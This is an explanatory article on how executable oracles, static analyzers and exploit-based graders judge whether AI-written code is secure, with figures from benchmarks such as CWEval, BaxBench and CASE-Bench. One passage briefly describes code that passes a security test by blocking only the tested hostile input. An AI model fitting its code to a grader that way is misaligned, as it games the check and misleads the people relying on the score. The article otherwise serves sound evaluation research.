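# Executable oracles for grading whether AI-written code is safe

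## Test oracles and what a passed security check can show

Some of the programs that large language models write contain security flaws. To measure how often this happens, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with a procedure for judging each program the model returns. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of tasks on which the model wrote safe code, meaning code without weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Because a benchmark may hold hundreds of tasks and researchers want to run it on many models, they use another program to judge the code, and the reliability of the percentage depends on that program.

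An *oracle* is the rule for deciding whether observed behaviour is acceptable. A *grader* is the complete system that returns a verdict on a program, including the oracle, the inputs, and the environment in which the program runs. A grader can give a wrong verdict even when its oracle is correct, for instance because none of the inputs exposes the flaw.

Security researchers have names for both kinds of flaw and individual flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public, numbered list of kinds of flaw. CWE-22, for example, is path traversal, in which an outsider's input makes a program access files it should not. A CVE is a publicly catalogued vulnerability in a particular piece of software, so one CWE can cover many CVEs. A *proof of concept* is an attack prepared in advance to show that a particular flaw is real.

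A program that unpacks an uploaded archive, such as a zip file, into a folder must never write outside that folder, whatever the archive contains. The name stored for each file can include folders, and whoever made the archive chose those names. If the program trusts them, it can write a file elsewhere on the disk, perhaps over a script that the server will later run.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and some way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect. Computers are good at producing inputs, but judging the behaviour is harder, and software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), covering the period from 1978, when William Howden introduced the term "test oracle", to 2012. They observed that researchers had worked on generating inputs for nearly four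 decades but had paid much less attention to checking results, which remained less well solved.

Elaine Weyuker gave the classic statement of the problem in a 1980 paper on "nontestable programs". People write some programs to find answers that nobody has yet, so a tester has nothing to compare the output with. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* recounts Weyuker's view that a full oracle is unusual in practice and that testers rely on partial ones. For example, someone who cannot multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in their head can still reject 7,000,000 as the answer. The ideas of an "oracle problem" and a "non-testable system" have since merged, and Patel and Hierons (2018) use the two terms interchangeably in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*.

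The archive program is testable in Weyuker's sense, because a careful person could work out where each file in a given archive belongs. Security checks nevertheless tend to use partial oracles, which test only for one thing that must not happen.

Barr and colleagues give the notion an exact form. A test, on their account, is a sequence of stimuli and responses. A stimulus is anything that can change what the program does, which includes the input but also configuration settings, the contents of a database or the state of a device. A response is anything a tester can observe, from the output to the running time. Write TA for the set of all such sequences. An oracle is then a partial function

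D : TA → {true, false}

that accepts a sequence or rejects it ("partial" means that it may have no answer for some sequences). Beside D they set an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which has an answer for every sequence and is always right. Nobody possesses G except in trivial cases, but it supplies two standards for D:

- D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that whatever the oracle accepts really is right.
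- D is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that the oracle accepts everything that is right.

In a security check, an unsound oracle lets a violation through and an incomplete one raises a false alarm. An oracle can easily be complete by accepting everything, or sound by rejecting everything. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, use the same definitions and point out that an earlier formal theory of testing counted an oracle that accepts everything as legitimate. They also observe that testers mostly design oracles to be complete, and that oracles in practice are rarely sound. This is because an oracle misses any fault that appears only outside its *oracle data*, their term for the part of the program's state that the oracle considers.

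Both definitions apply to runs of a program, so even a sound oracle establishes only that the runs it judged were fine. A grader with a sound oracle can still pass a vulnerable program (a *false negative*) if none of the grader's test inputs triggers the flaw.

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* retells an example from the tester Doug Hoffman, in which a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, so the test passes. But the program may also have taken ten hours, corrupted memory, or deleted something from the hard disk. Nobody can list every such condition in advance, and inspecting the machine afterwards has limits because it changes the machine's state. The danger with the archive program is similar. It can put all the expected files in the folder and write another file elsewhere, and a test that compares the folder's contents with a list of expected files will still pass.

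Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the judgement comes from. *Specified* oracles, the subject of 317 of the 694 publications in their survey, check behaviour against a formal specification. For the archive program, the relevant part could be one line: nothing outside the destination folder changes. *Derived* oracles (245 publications) check behaviour against other sources, such as documentation, an older version of the program or an independent program for the same job. If two unpackers put the same file in different places, at least one of them may be wrong. This group also includes metamorphic relations, rules that connect several runs of one program. For example, the values a program computes for e^a and e^−a should multiply to 1, so a tester can catch an error without knowing either value beforehand.

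*Implicit* oracles (76 publications) look for behaviour that is wrong in nearly any program, chiefly crashes. They take little effort to set up because nobody has to write down what the program is for. They are of little use against the archive flaw, because the operating system treats writing a file to the wrong folder as an ordinary successful write. Barr and colleagues also note that even a crash can be the desired behaviour in a system built to find crashes.

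The remaining 56 publications deal with cases that have no automatic oracle, so a human has to judge. Those judgments can be wrong, although the survey allows that on one philosophical view correctness simply is a human assessment. In one study it cites, people sorting rules that a tool had inferred from Java programs misclassified half of the incorrect ones. Similar errors could affect the human labels used to evaluate an automatic grader.

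### Why security is a hard case

A functional requirement pairs an input with an expected result, such as the files that should appear in a folder when a given archive is extracted. A security requirement rules something out for every input, including inputs an attacker has not yet devised. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a paper on documented arguments that software is trustworthy, describes such requirements as negative claims, for instance that the code does not contain specific exploitable weaknesses. Because there is no expected output to compare with, the tester has to decide what would count as a violation and then look for one.

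Usually nobody has stated the security requirement either. A developer asks the model to unpack an upload into a folder without adding that the code must never write anywhere else. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of research on secure code generation, gives some idea of how much this omission matters. It used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks with both functional and security tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a small OpenAI coding model of an earlier generation, passed both kinds of test on 60.5% of the tasks, and on 72.3% when the prompt included a security reminder. With the reminder, twenty tasks went from failing the security test to passing it, and six went from passing to failing.

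Part of what looks like inability comes from a requirement missing from the request. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the same experiment the reminder raised the figure for the open model Qwen2.5-14B only from 41.2% to 42.9%. When the prompt did not mention security, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini left familiar weaknesses in working code, including path traversal, the flaw in the archive example.

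There is also a logical difficulty that better wording of the request cannot remove. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a password, program or configuration is insecure, but never that it is secure. One break-in is enough to prove it insecure, while any period without one may still be followed by a break-in. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not show whether the password was strong enough or nobody had seriously tried to break it.

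One way around this is to replace "no bad outcomes" with defined goals, such as "never write outside the folder." Herley grants that defined goals are easier to reason about, because people can check whether a system meets them. But the original question remains, because an attacker can do something that the defender's model didn't cover when the goals were set. For example, an unpacker that never writes outside its folder can still bring a server down if an archive expands until it fills the disk.

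A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, which testing cannot, and a proof may be feasible for a rule as definite as the archive rule. But a security proof rests on assumptions about what an attacker cannot do. If one of those assumptions is wrong, a successful attack reveals the mistake.

Herley also argues that if nobody can observe that a thing is secure, nobody can refute the claim that some defence is *necessary* for security, because refuting it would take a secure thing that lacks the defence. A grader that marks a program down for omitting a recommended check may rest on such a claim. A definite goal helps here too, because it makes the claim refutable. Once the archive rule is stated, a program that follows it without the recommended check shows that the check is not necessary for meeting the rule.

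### Four ways to check the archive program

A static analyzer searches the source code, without running it, for any way a name from the archive can reach a file-writing command unchecked. An attack runs the program on an archive prepared with a hostile name, then looks for a file outside the folder. A fuzzer generates large numbers of archives, many of them malformed, and reports any that crash the program. A property-based test also generates many archives, but after each run it checks a stated rule, here that everything the program wrote is inside the folder.

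The four checks differ in their inputs and oracles, so a program can easily pass some and fail others. A plain fuzzer with a crash detector could test an unpacker for a week and report nothing, even if the unpacker writes files to any path the archive specifies.

### From "passed" to "safe"

An assurance case, as *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes it, connects evidence to a claim by an explicit argument. A benchmark score rarely comes with one. The evidence is a set of passes, the claim is that the model writes safe code, and the step between them needs at least these premises:

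1. The grader checks the right property.
2. Its inputs reach the flaw, if there is one.
3. The violation would be visible to the oracle.
4. The program works.
5. Nothing has fitted the code to the check.
6. The tasks represent what people use the model for.

A pass is evidence only about the property that the oracle tests. That property can differ from the intended one in obvious ways, as with the crash detector, or in small ones. For example, a check that looks for new files outside the folder will miss an old file that the program has overwritten. Patir and colleagues argue that a clean result from a static check is a property of the checker, since tools cover some languages, frameworks and kinds of flaw much better than others, while executing an attack measures a property of the code itself.

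**Reaching the flaw and seeing the violation.** The testing literature has a model for both of these premises. It begins with three terms, which lecture slides from George Mason University set out. A *fault* is a mistake in the program, an *error* is an incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a *failure* is incorrect behaviour visible from outside. For a tester to observe a failure, four things have to happen:

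- *Reach*: the test executes the faulty place in the program.
- *Infect*: the program's state becomes incorrect.
- *Propagate*: the incorrect state makes some part of the output or final state incorrect.
- *Reveal*: the tester or the oracle observes part of what is incorrect.

In the archive program, the fault is a missing check on file names. Any archive that contains a file makes the program reach the place where the check should be, but the missing check makes no difference for an ordinary archive, because all its names lead into the folder. Infection needs a hostile name, one from which the program computes a location outside the folder. Propagation needs the write to succeed, and it may fail for a reason unrelated to the code, such as a test environment that forbids writing there. Revealing the violation needs an oracle that checks outside the folder. The vulnerable program passes if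 any of these four conditions is not met.

Earlier versions of the model stopped at propagation. The extra condition matters because, as *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains, a test can pass even when the final state is mostly wrong, if the oracle checks only the parts that are right. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, illustrate this with a small billing program in which a fault switches off a customer's membership after a payment. The test passes because it checks only that the charge went through and the wallet is empty, not whether the membership is still active.

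Du and colleagues also measured how often each step happens. They planted 43,577 small artificial faults in ten open-source Java projects, ran the projects' own tests, and compared the program's memory at several checkpoints with that of an unaltered run. More than 1.1 million test runs reached a fault. The program's state became incorrect in 64.3% to 94.1% of those runs, depending on the project. When it did, the error spread to the test code in 84.9% to 92.6% of cases.

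The projects differed most in the last step, whether a test failed once an error had reached the test code. In nine of the projects, between 60.3% and 95.2% of the runs in which an error reached the test code ended in a failed test. In the tenth, jline-reader, errors reached the test code in about three quarters of all runs, but only 22% of all runs failed. On average across the ten projects, the existing tests could potentially have caught 51.8% of the faults that survived every test, if something had checked the state that was already wrong.

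One type of planted fault deletes a call to a procedure that returns no value, so the call matters only for its side effects. This fault is especially close to the security case because writing a file to the wrong place is also a side effect. Of the runs in which such a deletion left an error the test could observe, only 25% failed. The percentages should not be applied to security benchmarks, since they come from artificial faults and ordinary functional tests, but security tests may well miss side effects too.

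*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), however, reports a conclusion by Lin and others that planted faults go undetected mainly because the error does not propagate. This may be compatible with Du and colleagues' finding, because they count an error as propagated once it is anywhere in the memory that the test code can access, even if it does not appear in the program's output.

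Test inputs and oracles also interact, so it makes little sense to rate either alone. Staats and colleagues give an example. A program should read a number in each round and output it in the next, but it mistakenly doubles the number first. There are 100 possible inputs. One tester runs every possible one-round test, and another runs a single randomly chosen two-round test. The chance of finding the fault is as follows.

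| | Oracle sees the output only | Oracle also sees the internal variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All one-round tests | 0 | 1 |
| One two-round test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

The single longer test is far better with the output-only oracle, because the wrong number never reaches the output in one round, but the short tests are better with the oracle that checks more than the output. Since the better set of inputs depends on what the oracle checks, a benchmark should report that as well as how many attacks it ran.

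A program is vulnerable if at least one input makes it break a security rule. A successful attack produces such an input, so it proves the flaw, provided that the oracle judged the run correctly and the test environment did not create a weakness that no real installation would have. The program is still vulnerable even if it passes every other test.

A program is safe if *no* attack input succeeds against it, and a failed attack rules out only one input. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026) reminds students that testing can show the presence of faults but never their absence. A failed attack may not rule out even the one input it tried. If the grader runs the program on a hostile archive and finds no stray file, the program may have rejected the file's name. It may also have stopped with an unrelated error before it reached that file, the attack may have assumed a folder layout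 that the program does not use, or the file may have landed somewhere the grader did not look. The verdict is the same in all of these cases.

This qualifies Patir and colleagues' contrast between static checks and executed attacks. A successful attack does measure the code, but a failed one shows at most that the code withstood that attack in that environment, and only if the attack was properly delivered.

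Code that doesn't work can still pass a security test. An unpacker that fails on every archive, for example, never writes outside its folder. Patir and colleagues therefore don't report security rates on their own, and instead count the tasks whose code passes both the functional and the security tests (the *joint pass rate*). This matters most when working code is rare. On BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web applications, Qwen2.5-14B produced a working program on only 12.8% of the tasks.

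A pass is evidence that code meets a requirement only as long as passing code tends to meet it. This may not hold when the code's author, human or machine, uses the grader's verdicts to write the code. For example, an unpacker that rejects the one hostile name in the test but accepts every other would pass. Patir and colleagues warn that a system that revises its code in response to test results can satisfy the oracle while missing the principle behind it.

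The remaining step is to generalize from the benchmark programs to the model, which requires tasks that represent how the model is used. Patir and colleagues find that benchmarks concentrate on a few weakness classes and languages, especially Python, and that most of them test isolated functions. The two benchmarks they used for their own measurements, CWEval and BaxBench, are broader than most but cover only 31 and 13 weakness classes, respectively. A model may handle the archive task well as a new Python function but get it wrong when the unpacking code is part of a large existing server in another language, where a settings file sets the destination folder and three other components write to the same disk.

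## Static analyzers, which judge code without running it

Developers used static analyzers long before language models wrote code, so researchers could use existing tools to grade how safe that code was. In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, with manual review and CodeQL, an analyzer from GitHub. They found vulnerabilities in 40% of 1,689 programs, according to *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026).

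Later studies kept the analyzer but often left out the manual review. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) examines nine studies published in leading software-engineering venues in 2025. Eight assessed code with a static analyzer, and four of those eight involved no manual inspection. Ten of the 15 benchmarks that Damie and colleagues compare also rely on an analyzer for all or part of the verdict.

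One of the ten is CyberSecEval, which Meta released in 2023 with its own detector. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, point out that this detector searches for insecure coding practices, not specific vulnerabilities. A hit therefore means the code does something risky, which an attacker may or may not be able to exploit.

### How an analyzer reaches a verdict

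The simplest analyzers match patterns in the text. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) call this syntactic analysis in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*. Their example is a search for calls to dangerous C functions such as strcpy, which copies text without checking that it fits. The method works even on code that doesn't compile.

*Semantic* analysis also considers what the code does with its data. The tool turns the source into a more abstract model, such as a graph of function calls or of the order in which statements can execute, and runs its checks on that model. CodeQL works this way. Its rules are written in a query language and kept separate from its engine, so a benchmark's designers can add rules without changing the tool.

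For a flaw such as path traversal, the procedure goes roughly as follows, with the archive program as the example:

1. CodeQL builds a database of facts about the code, including which values flow into which variables and calls.
2. The rule lists untrusted *sources*, the places where outside data enters. Here they are the file names stored in the archive.
3. It lists dangerous operations, or *sinks*. Here the sink is the command that opens a file for writing.
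4. It lists recognised safeguards, such as a check that the complete path lies inside the destination folder.
5. The engine searches the model for any route from a source to a sink that bypasses the safeguards. If it finds one, it raises an alarm and shows the route.

The benchmark then adds a step of its own, by counting a program as secure if there is no alarm.

A static analyzer is an executable oracle in a slightly loose sense. Barr and colleagues defined an oracle over stimuli and responses, but static analysis produces neither, because it runs the analyzer and takes the graded program only as input. The verdict concerns behaviour that the code could have if the analyzer's model is right. The analyzer still turns every program into a pass or a fail by a fixed procedure, as a benchmark needs. It can find a fault without a hostile archive reaching it or a stray file appearing on the disk,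 but the model must correctly represent how both could happen.

### Why the verdicts err in both directions

Any analyzer that always gives a yes-or-no answer must get some programs wrong, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an unpacker performs a long calculation and writes a file outside its folder only if the calculation ends. To judge the unpacker correctly, an analyzer would have to determine whether the calculation ends. Designers can only influence which programs their analyzer gets wrong. If they treat every route in the model as possible, the tool will raise alarms about routes that no run can take. If they ignore routes that are hard to follow, it will miss flaws.

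*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a false alarm and a missed flaw from CodeQL. In one C program, CodeQL warned that printing a number into a block of memory might overflow it, even though the number was between 0 and 1, printed to two decimals, and the block had room for 100 characters. CodeQL raised no alarm about another program that requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded, which can cause a crash.

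Some analyzers avoid missing flaws by checking for a narrower range of them. The US standards agency NIST organises the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), in which toolmakers run their products on code that NIST supplies. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a track of the sixth exposition that required every definite statement a tool made about a place in the code to be correct. Two analyzers for C, Astrée and Frama-C, met the criteria on a large suite of small artificial programs. The flaws were low-level errors such as division by zero or reading outside a block of memory. The C language defines what counts as such an error, but not which folder an unpacker may write to.

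Many mistakes have more ordinary causes than undecidability, such as missing rules. Dai and colleagues note that CodeQL has no rules for some weakness classes, so it can't detect those weaknesses. Lipp and colleagues tested six analyzers on 192 known vulnerabilities. Nineteen belonged to the two broad classes that the fewest tools supported, and all six tools together found two of those 19 when a detection also had to name the right class.

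An analyzer's rule for a class of vulnerability can also cover only some of its forms. Dai and colleagues show a function that runs a shell script supplied by the user. They count it as command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands, but CodeQL didn't flag it with either its default or its extended rules. The label is debatable, because the task was to run the user's script. People who label code by hand have to decide what the task required, and whether the analyzer missed a flaw sometimes depends on that decision.

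Analyzers can also misjudge safeguards, because a rule recognises only those on its list. If a project has its own function for cleaning file names, the analyzer may flag code that uses it correctly. Delaitre and colleagues describe a related difficulty with one of their test suites, whose programs replaced standard memory and text functions with custom ones. Such replacements can hinder an analyzer until someone configures it to recognise them. Developers who use these tools write their own rules and suppress false alarms over time, but benchmarks usually run analyzers on each new program without this tuning.

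Finally, the tool needs code that it can process. CyberSecEval's samples are fragments of open-source code, many with syntax errors or missing dependencies. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reran CyberSecEval's detector on the benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples, and it flagged only 562. A model that returned the original vulnerable code in that form would therefore have passed about seven times in ten. Analyzers can also fail on large programs. Lipp and colleagues ran CodeQL for more than two weeks on Binutils, a set of tools for compiled code, and got no results. A grader that counts the absence of warnings as a pass would have rated Binutils secure, although it contained 59 of the study's vulnerabilities.

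### The URL-redirect case

Peng and colleagues found a small task on which one CodeQL rule both flags secure code and misses insecure code. The task comes from SecurityEval, an older benchmark that uses CodeQL as a grader. In the task, a web application receives an address from a user and sends the browser there. If the application accepts any address, an attacker can spread links that appear to lead to a trusted site but take people somewhere else. A secure version redirects only to addresses on a trusted domain.

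The CodeQL rule "incomplete URL substring sanitization" searches for programs that check a URL as ordinary text, using the Python operations `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. Such checks are often weak because the trusted name can appear in a part of the URL that doesn't affect where the browser goes.

The rule caught two insecure versions of the program, missed two others that differed only slightly from them, and flagged a secure version. It describes how insecure code tends to be written, whereas the requirement is about where the browser ends up. The rule can therefore miss an insecure program that makes the same poor comparison in a way that isn't on the list, and flag a secure program that uses a listed operation harmlessly, for instance on a host name it has already separated from the rest of the address.

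Peng and colleagues chose this case to argue for their own benchmark, which runs the code, so the case shows that both errors occur but not how often. Firouzi and Ghafari found a similar case. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, frequently wrote a redirect that matched the address against a pattern for one domain but never checked the host name it had extracted. The human reviewers judged the code vulnerable, but the analyzers did not flag it.

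### Error rates on code that models wrote

A grader's *recall* is the share of vulnerable programs it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable. To measure either, someone has to determine which programs are vulnerable, usually by reading them. Three recent studies did this for AI-written code and got very different results for CodeQL.

| Hand check | Grader | Recall | Precision |
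| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dai and colleagues, 42 programs | CodeQL | 10% | 100% |
| | Bearer | 43% | 60% |
| | Bandit | 14% | 60% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 53% |
| | Llama 3.3-70B | 100% | 50% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, 1,080 programs | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Sun and colleagues, 40 programs | CodeQL | 90% | 95% |

Dai and colleagues tested four techniques meant to make models write safer code, using up to seven models and two collections of Python tasks, BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) and an extended version of SecCodePLT (1,201). They graded the results with three analyzers, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit. CodeQL passed almost all the code, with or without the techniques. On BigCodeBench, CodeQL rated 99% of GPT-4o's code secure, while Bandit rated 75% secure and Bearer 64%.

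The gap partly reflects which weaknesses each tool checks for. In the code from one model and technique, Bearer's most frequent finding was a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, reported 200 times. Such an algorithm may be harmless depending on its use, as when a weak hash function is used only to detect accidental file damage. On the same code, Bandit reported slightly more findings than Bearer, but none in two weakness classes that at least one other tool detected.

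To settle the disagreement, the researchers took a random sample of the programs that Mistral, a small open model, had written using one of the techniques. The text gives the sample size as 44, but the published counts add up to 42, of which 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL missed 19 of the 21, Bandit 18 and Bearer 12. Elsewhere the paper says only that CodeQL can miss "more than 20%" of vulnerabilities in generated code, a much lower figure, and gives no breakdown for it.

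They also asked two language models to act as scanners, and these made the opposite mistake of flagging secure code. Llama flagged all 42 programs, so its perfect recall is no evidence that it can tell vulnerable programs from secure ones. Qwen missed only one vulnerable program but flagged 18 of the 21 secure ones. It reported that one program leaked sensitive information through its log, although the program had no log. Both models date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would do.

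Firouzi and Ghafari's study uses a far larger sample, with ten GPT-4o programs for each of 108 tasks. One reviewer labelled all 1,080 for the weakness that the task was meant to elicit, and a second independently labelled 108 of them, with very high agreement. The reviewers found 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep, another widely used analyzer, classified 60% as secure, and CodeQL classified 80% as secure. Semgrep's figure was close to the reviewers' only because its errors nearly cancelled out. Its recall and precision imply that it missed about 190 vulnerable programs and flagged about 210 secure ones. Some of the false alarms may have been real flaws of another kind, because the reviewers looked for only one weakness in each program.

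CodeQL did much better in Sun and colleagues' check, where it agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. The most likely reason is that the rules fitted the tasks. The study used 41 rules, 12 of them written for these scenarios, and earlier researchers had inspected the rules by hand and had two errors fixed. The sampling also inflated recall, because the sample was balanced between programs that CodeQL had flagged and programs that it had passed, while in a typical run most programs pass. If four in five had passed and the error rates had stayed the same, recall would have been about 70%.

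Readers of a benchmark that uses CodeQL need to know which rules it ran and how well those rules catch the flaws in its tasks, because they can learn little from the tool's name alone.

### Known vulnerabilities in real programs

The evidence from before AI-written code is also discouraging. Lipp and colleagues ran five free analyzers and one commercial product on 27 open-source programs with 1.15 million lines of code, mostly in C. The study covered 192 publicly documented vulnerabilities. An analyzer often marks the place where a flaw takes effect rather than the line that causes it, so the researchers compared whole functions instead of lines. They counted detections in four ways, and the table gives the share of vulnerabilities missed under each.

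| What counts as a detection | Best single tool | Best combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One affected function flagged, for any reason | 47% | 30% |
| One affected function flagged, with the right class of flaw | 70% | 57% |
| All affected functions flagged, for any reason | 64% | 43% |
| All affected functions flagged, with the right class of flaw | 80% | 69% |

The loosest count most resembles a grader that fails a program for any alarm, and it includes some lucky hits. Combining tools improved detection, but it also raised the share of all functions flagged by 15 percentage points, and most of those functions had no known flaw. More elaborate analysis did not always perform better. Flawfinder, which matches patterns, found about as many vulnerabilities as CodeQL on two of the four counts while flagging fewer functions, although CodeQL's failure on Binutils lowered its results.

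These results are much worse than those from artificial test programs. Infer, one of the free tools, had found 79% of the flaws in a standard artificial suite, but it was among the weakest on the real vulnerabilities. The tested versions date from 2018 to 2020, so current ones may do better.

Results from NIST's exposition support the idea that the difficulty of the bugs explains much of the gap. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, the tools that found anything detected on average 9% of the 49 existing bugs and 29% of the 26 that the organisers had inserted, which were simpler on average. For the 16 simplest bugs in the program, most of them confined to a single function, recall ranged from 25% to 69%. One tool found one of the 12 hardest bugs, and the others found none. The toolmakers ran the tools in 2018 and 2019, and Delaitre and colleagues warn against using the data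 to rank them.

Analyzers might do better on benchmark tasks than on Wireshark, because the tasks are usually short functions. The recall figures of 34% and 54% in Firouzi and Ghafari's study suggest they do, but the languages and flaws differ too much for a direct comparison.

It is also unclear how many alarms point to flaws an attacker could exploit. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analyzers and found that only 11.8% came with a claim to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability. Some of the others may have found one that nobody tried to exploit. Nearly all the analyzers had been evaluated on custom benchmarks, so their published accuracy is hard to compare.

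### Why researchers use them anyway

Static analyzers can scan a large codebase in less than an hour, as Lipp and colleagues note, while a fuzzer needs special preparation for each program and then hours of running. Speed matters in studies such as Sun and colleagues', which generated 750 programs for each prompt and model version, far too many for anyone to read. The same version of an analyzer with the same rules should also give the same result on the same code next year, which is harder to guarantee with a human reviewer or a language model.

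The strongest technical argument for static analyzers is that they examine code that no test runs. For example, an unpacker might check file names in zip files but omit the check in the branch for a rare format. A test suite without an archive in that format never reaches the fault, but an analyzer examines that branch like any other code and can report the exact line. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Görz et al., 2025) tested five analyzers and 13 fuzzers on more than 100 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and the two kinds of tool found almost entirely different vulnerabilities. Grading without analyzers would therefore miss flaws that running the code does not easily expose.

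NIST concluded that static analysis is useful for finding real security bugs in large programs. This is compatible with the poor recall figures, because developers and benchmarks use the tools differently. A developer benefits from every correct alarm and is no worse off for a missed flaw, as long as they don't take the absence of an alarm as proof of safety. In a benchmark, code with no alarms is scored as safe, so each missed flaw counts as a success for the model.

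Sun and colleagues chose CodeQL because it is scalable and reproducible, but they call their score a "static-analysis-based security proxy" and base their conclusions on differences between methods instead of absolute levels. They also repeated part of the evaluation on a benchmark that adds a second analyzer. Comparing methods is reasonable if the analyzer's errors affect all of them about equally, but they may not. When Dai and colleagues applied four safety techniques to Mistral on BigCodeBench, Bandit recorded a decline in security for three, while Bearer recorded one only for CodeGuard+. Some of the apparent improvements in their study came from code that no longer did its task.

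## Exploits as graders, which attack the program and observe the effect

An exploit-based grader runs the program, attacks it with a prewritten exploit, and checks whether the exploit had the effect an attacker would want. A successful exploit demonstrates that the program is vulnerable, whereas a static analyzer predicts what the program could do, and that prediction depends on the accuracy of the analyzer's model. The drawbacks of exploit-based grading are that someone has to write each exploit, the program has to run, and the result covers only the exploits that were written.

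### How CASE-Bench grades a program

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader of this kind. Its benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks from 144 CVEs in 51 open-source projects. Each task starts from the project as it stood just before its developers fixed the flaw. The researchers cut out the vulnerable code, typically about ten lines, and describe what it should do without mentioning an attack or a defence. The model receives the description, the rest of the file and, in most conditions, other code from the project. It then writes the missing code without being told the task concerns security.

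One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, an image library. Unlike the library's other readers, its GIF reader did not check whether an image's stated dimensions were zero, so it could divide by zero. The task description mentions the dimensions but not this possibility. With four different selections of surrounding code, GPT-5.4 wrote a reader that passed every functional test and still had the flaw.

The grader proceeds as follows:

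1. It starts a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from earlier runs.
2. It inserts the model's code, then builds and starts the project, with a limit of five minutes.
3. It runs functional tests that experts wrote, with 4.6 inputs per task on average. They include harmless inputs that take the same route through the program as the attack.
4. It replays the proof of concept.
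5. It checks for an effect that the experts defined in advance. For memory flaws this can be a report from a *sanitizer*, instrumentation that stops a running program when it misuses memory. For web flaws it can be an action that the attacker had no permission to perform.

Code that passes the functional tests but shows the effect counts as *correct but exploitable*. Code counts as secure only if it passes the functional tests and the proof of concept runs to completion without the effect. If the test equipment fails, the grader repeats the run instead of returning a verdict.

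These rules address some of the ways a failed attack can make unsafe code look safe. The harmless inputs show that the route to the vulnerable place works, and the completion rule excludes attacks that stopped halfway. The attack may still not suit the new code, because the model may have arranged it differently from the original.

Judging by effect also avoids penalising secure code that differs from the developers' fix. A model could check the image's dimensions inside the GIF reader, as the neighbouring readers do, or in a function that the GIF reader calls first. Both versions prevent the division by zero and pass, whereas a grader that compared the code with the developers' fix might accept only one. To test this, a reviewer wrote a secure alternative for every task before seeing the developers' fix, and the exploit-based grader accepted nearly all of them.

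A task from OpenEMR, a medical records system, shows how the functional tests and the attack work together. Before the fix, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. Some of the generated programs checked only that the user had logged in, which did not stop the attack because the attacker had an account. Others required administrator rights, which stopped the attacker but also blocked a clinician in the functional tests who was entitled to make the change. Four programs checked the correct permission, but only after processing the request. A reviewer or an analyzer searching for the permission check could easily have approved them.

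The method limits which flaws a benchmark can include. Yu and colleagues chose 236 candidate CVEs but dropped many, including 41 because the old version of the project would not build and 30 because the attack did not reproduce. They acknowledge that the selection favours reproducible flaws. Flaws that depend on exact timing or an unusual configuration are probably underrepresented, though a real attacker can retry until an attack works.

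### What counts as an effect

Other benchmarks define the effect differently and use different kinds of tasks. CWEval (Peng and colleagues) uses short tasks that depend on little outside code. In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), models write the complete server side of a web application. The tasks in SusVibes, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), are features that developers of Python projects once implemented with a flaw and later fixed. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on flaws in the internal code of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company.

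| Benchmark | Code under test | What counts as a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CWEval | 119 short tasks | Wrong output, exceeding a time limit, invalid memory access, or damage to data |
| BaxBench | 392 web applications | Effects visible in responses, files, the database or resource use |
| SusVibes | 186 features in large projects | Failure of a test based on the one that came with the developers' fix |
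| SecCodeBench-V2 | 98 functions in complete projects | A prepared attack triggers the flaw, or a panel of language models finds one |

CWEval checks more than a function's output. It compiles C programs with a sanitizer to catch invalid memory access, and it detects flaws that let an attacker tie up a server by checking whether the program finishes in time. Every task has a secure and an insecure reference program. The insecure one must pass the functional tests and fail a security test, which shows that the flaw can exist in code a programmer would accept.

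BaxBench combines 28 application descriptions with 14 web frameworks in six programming languages. The attacks for each application can be run against a version built in any of the frameworks because they use only the web interface specified in the description. The attacks for one application cover 3.3 weakness classes on average.

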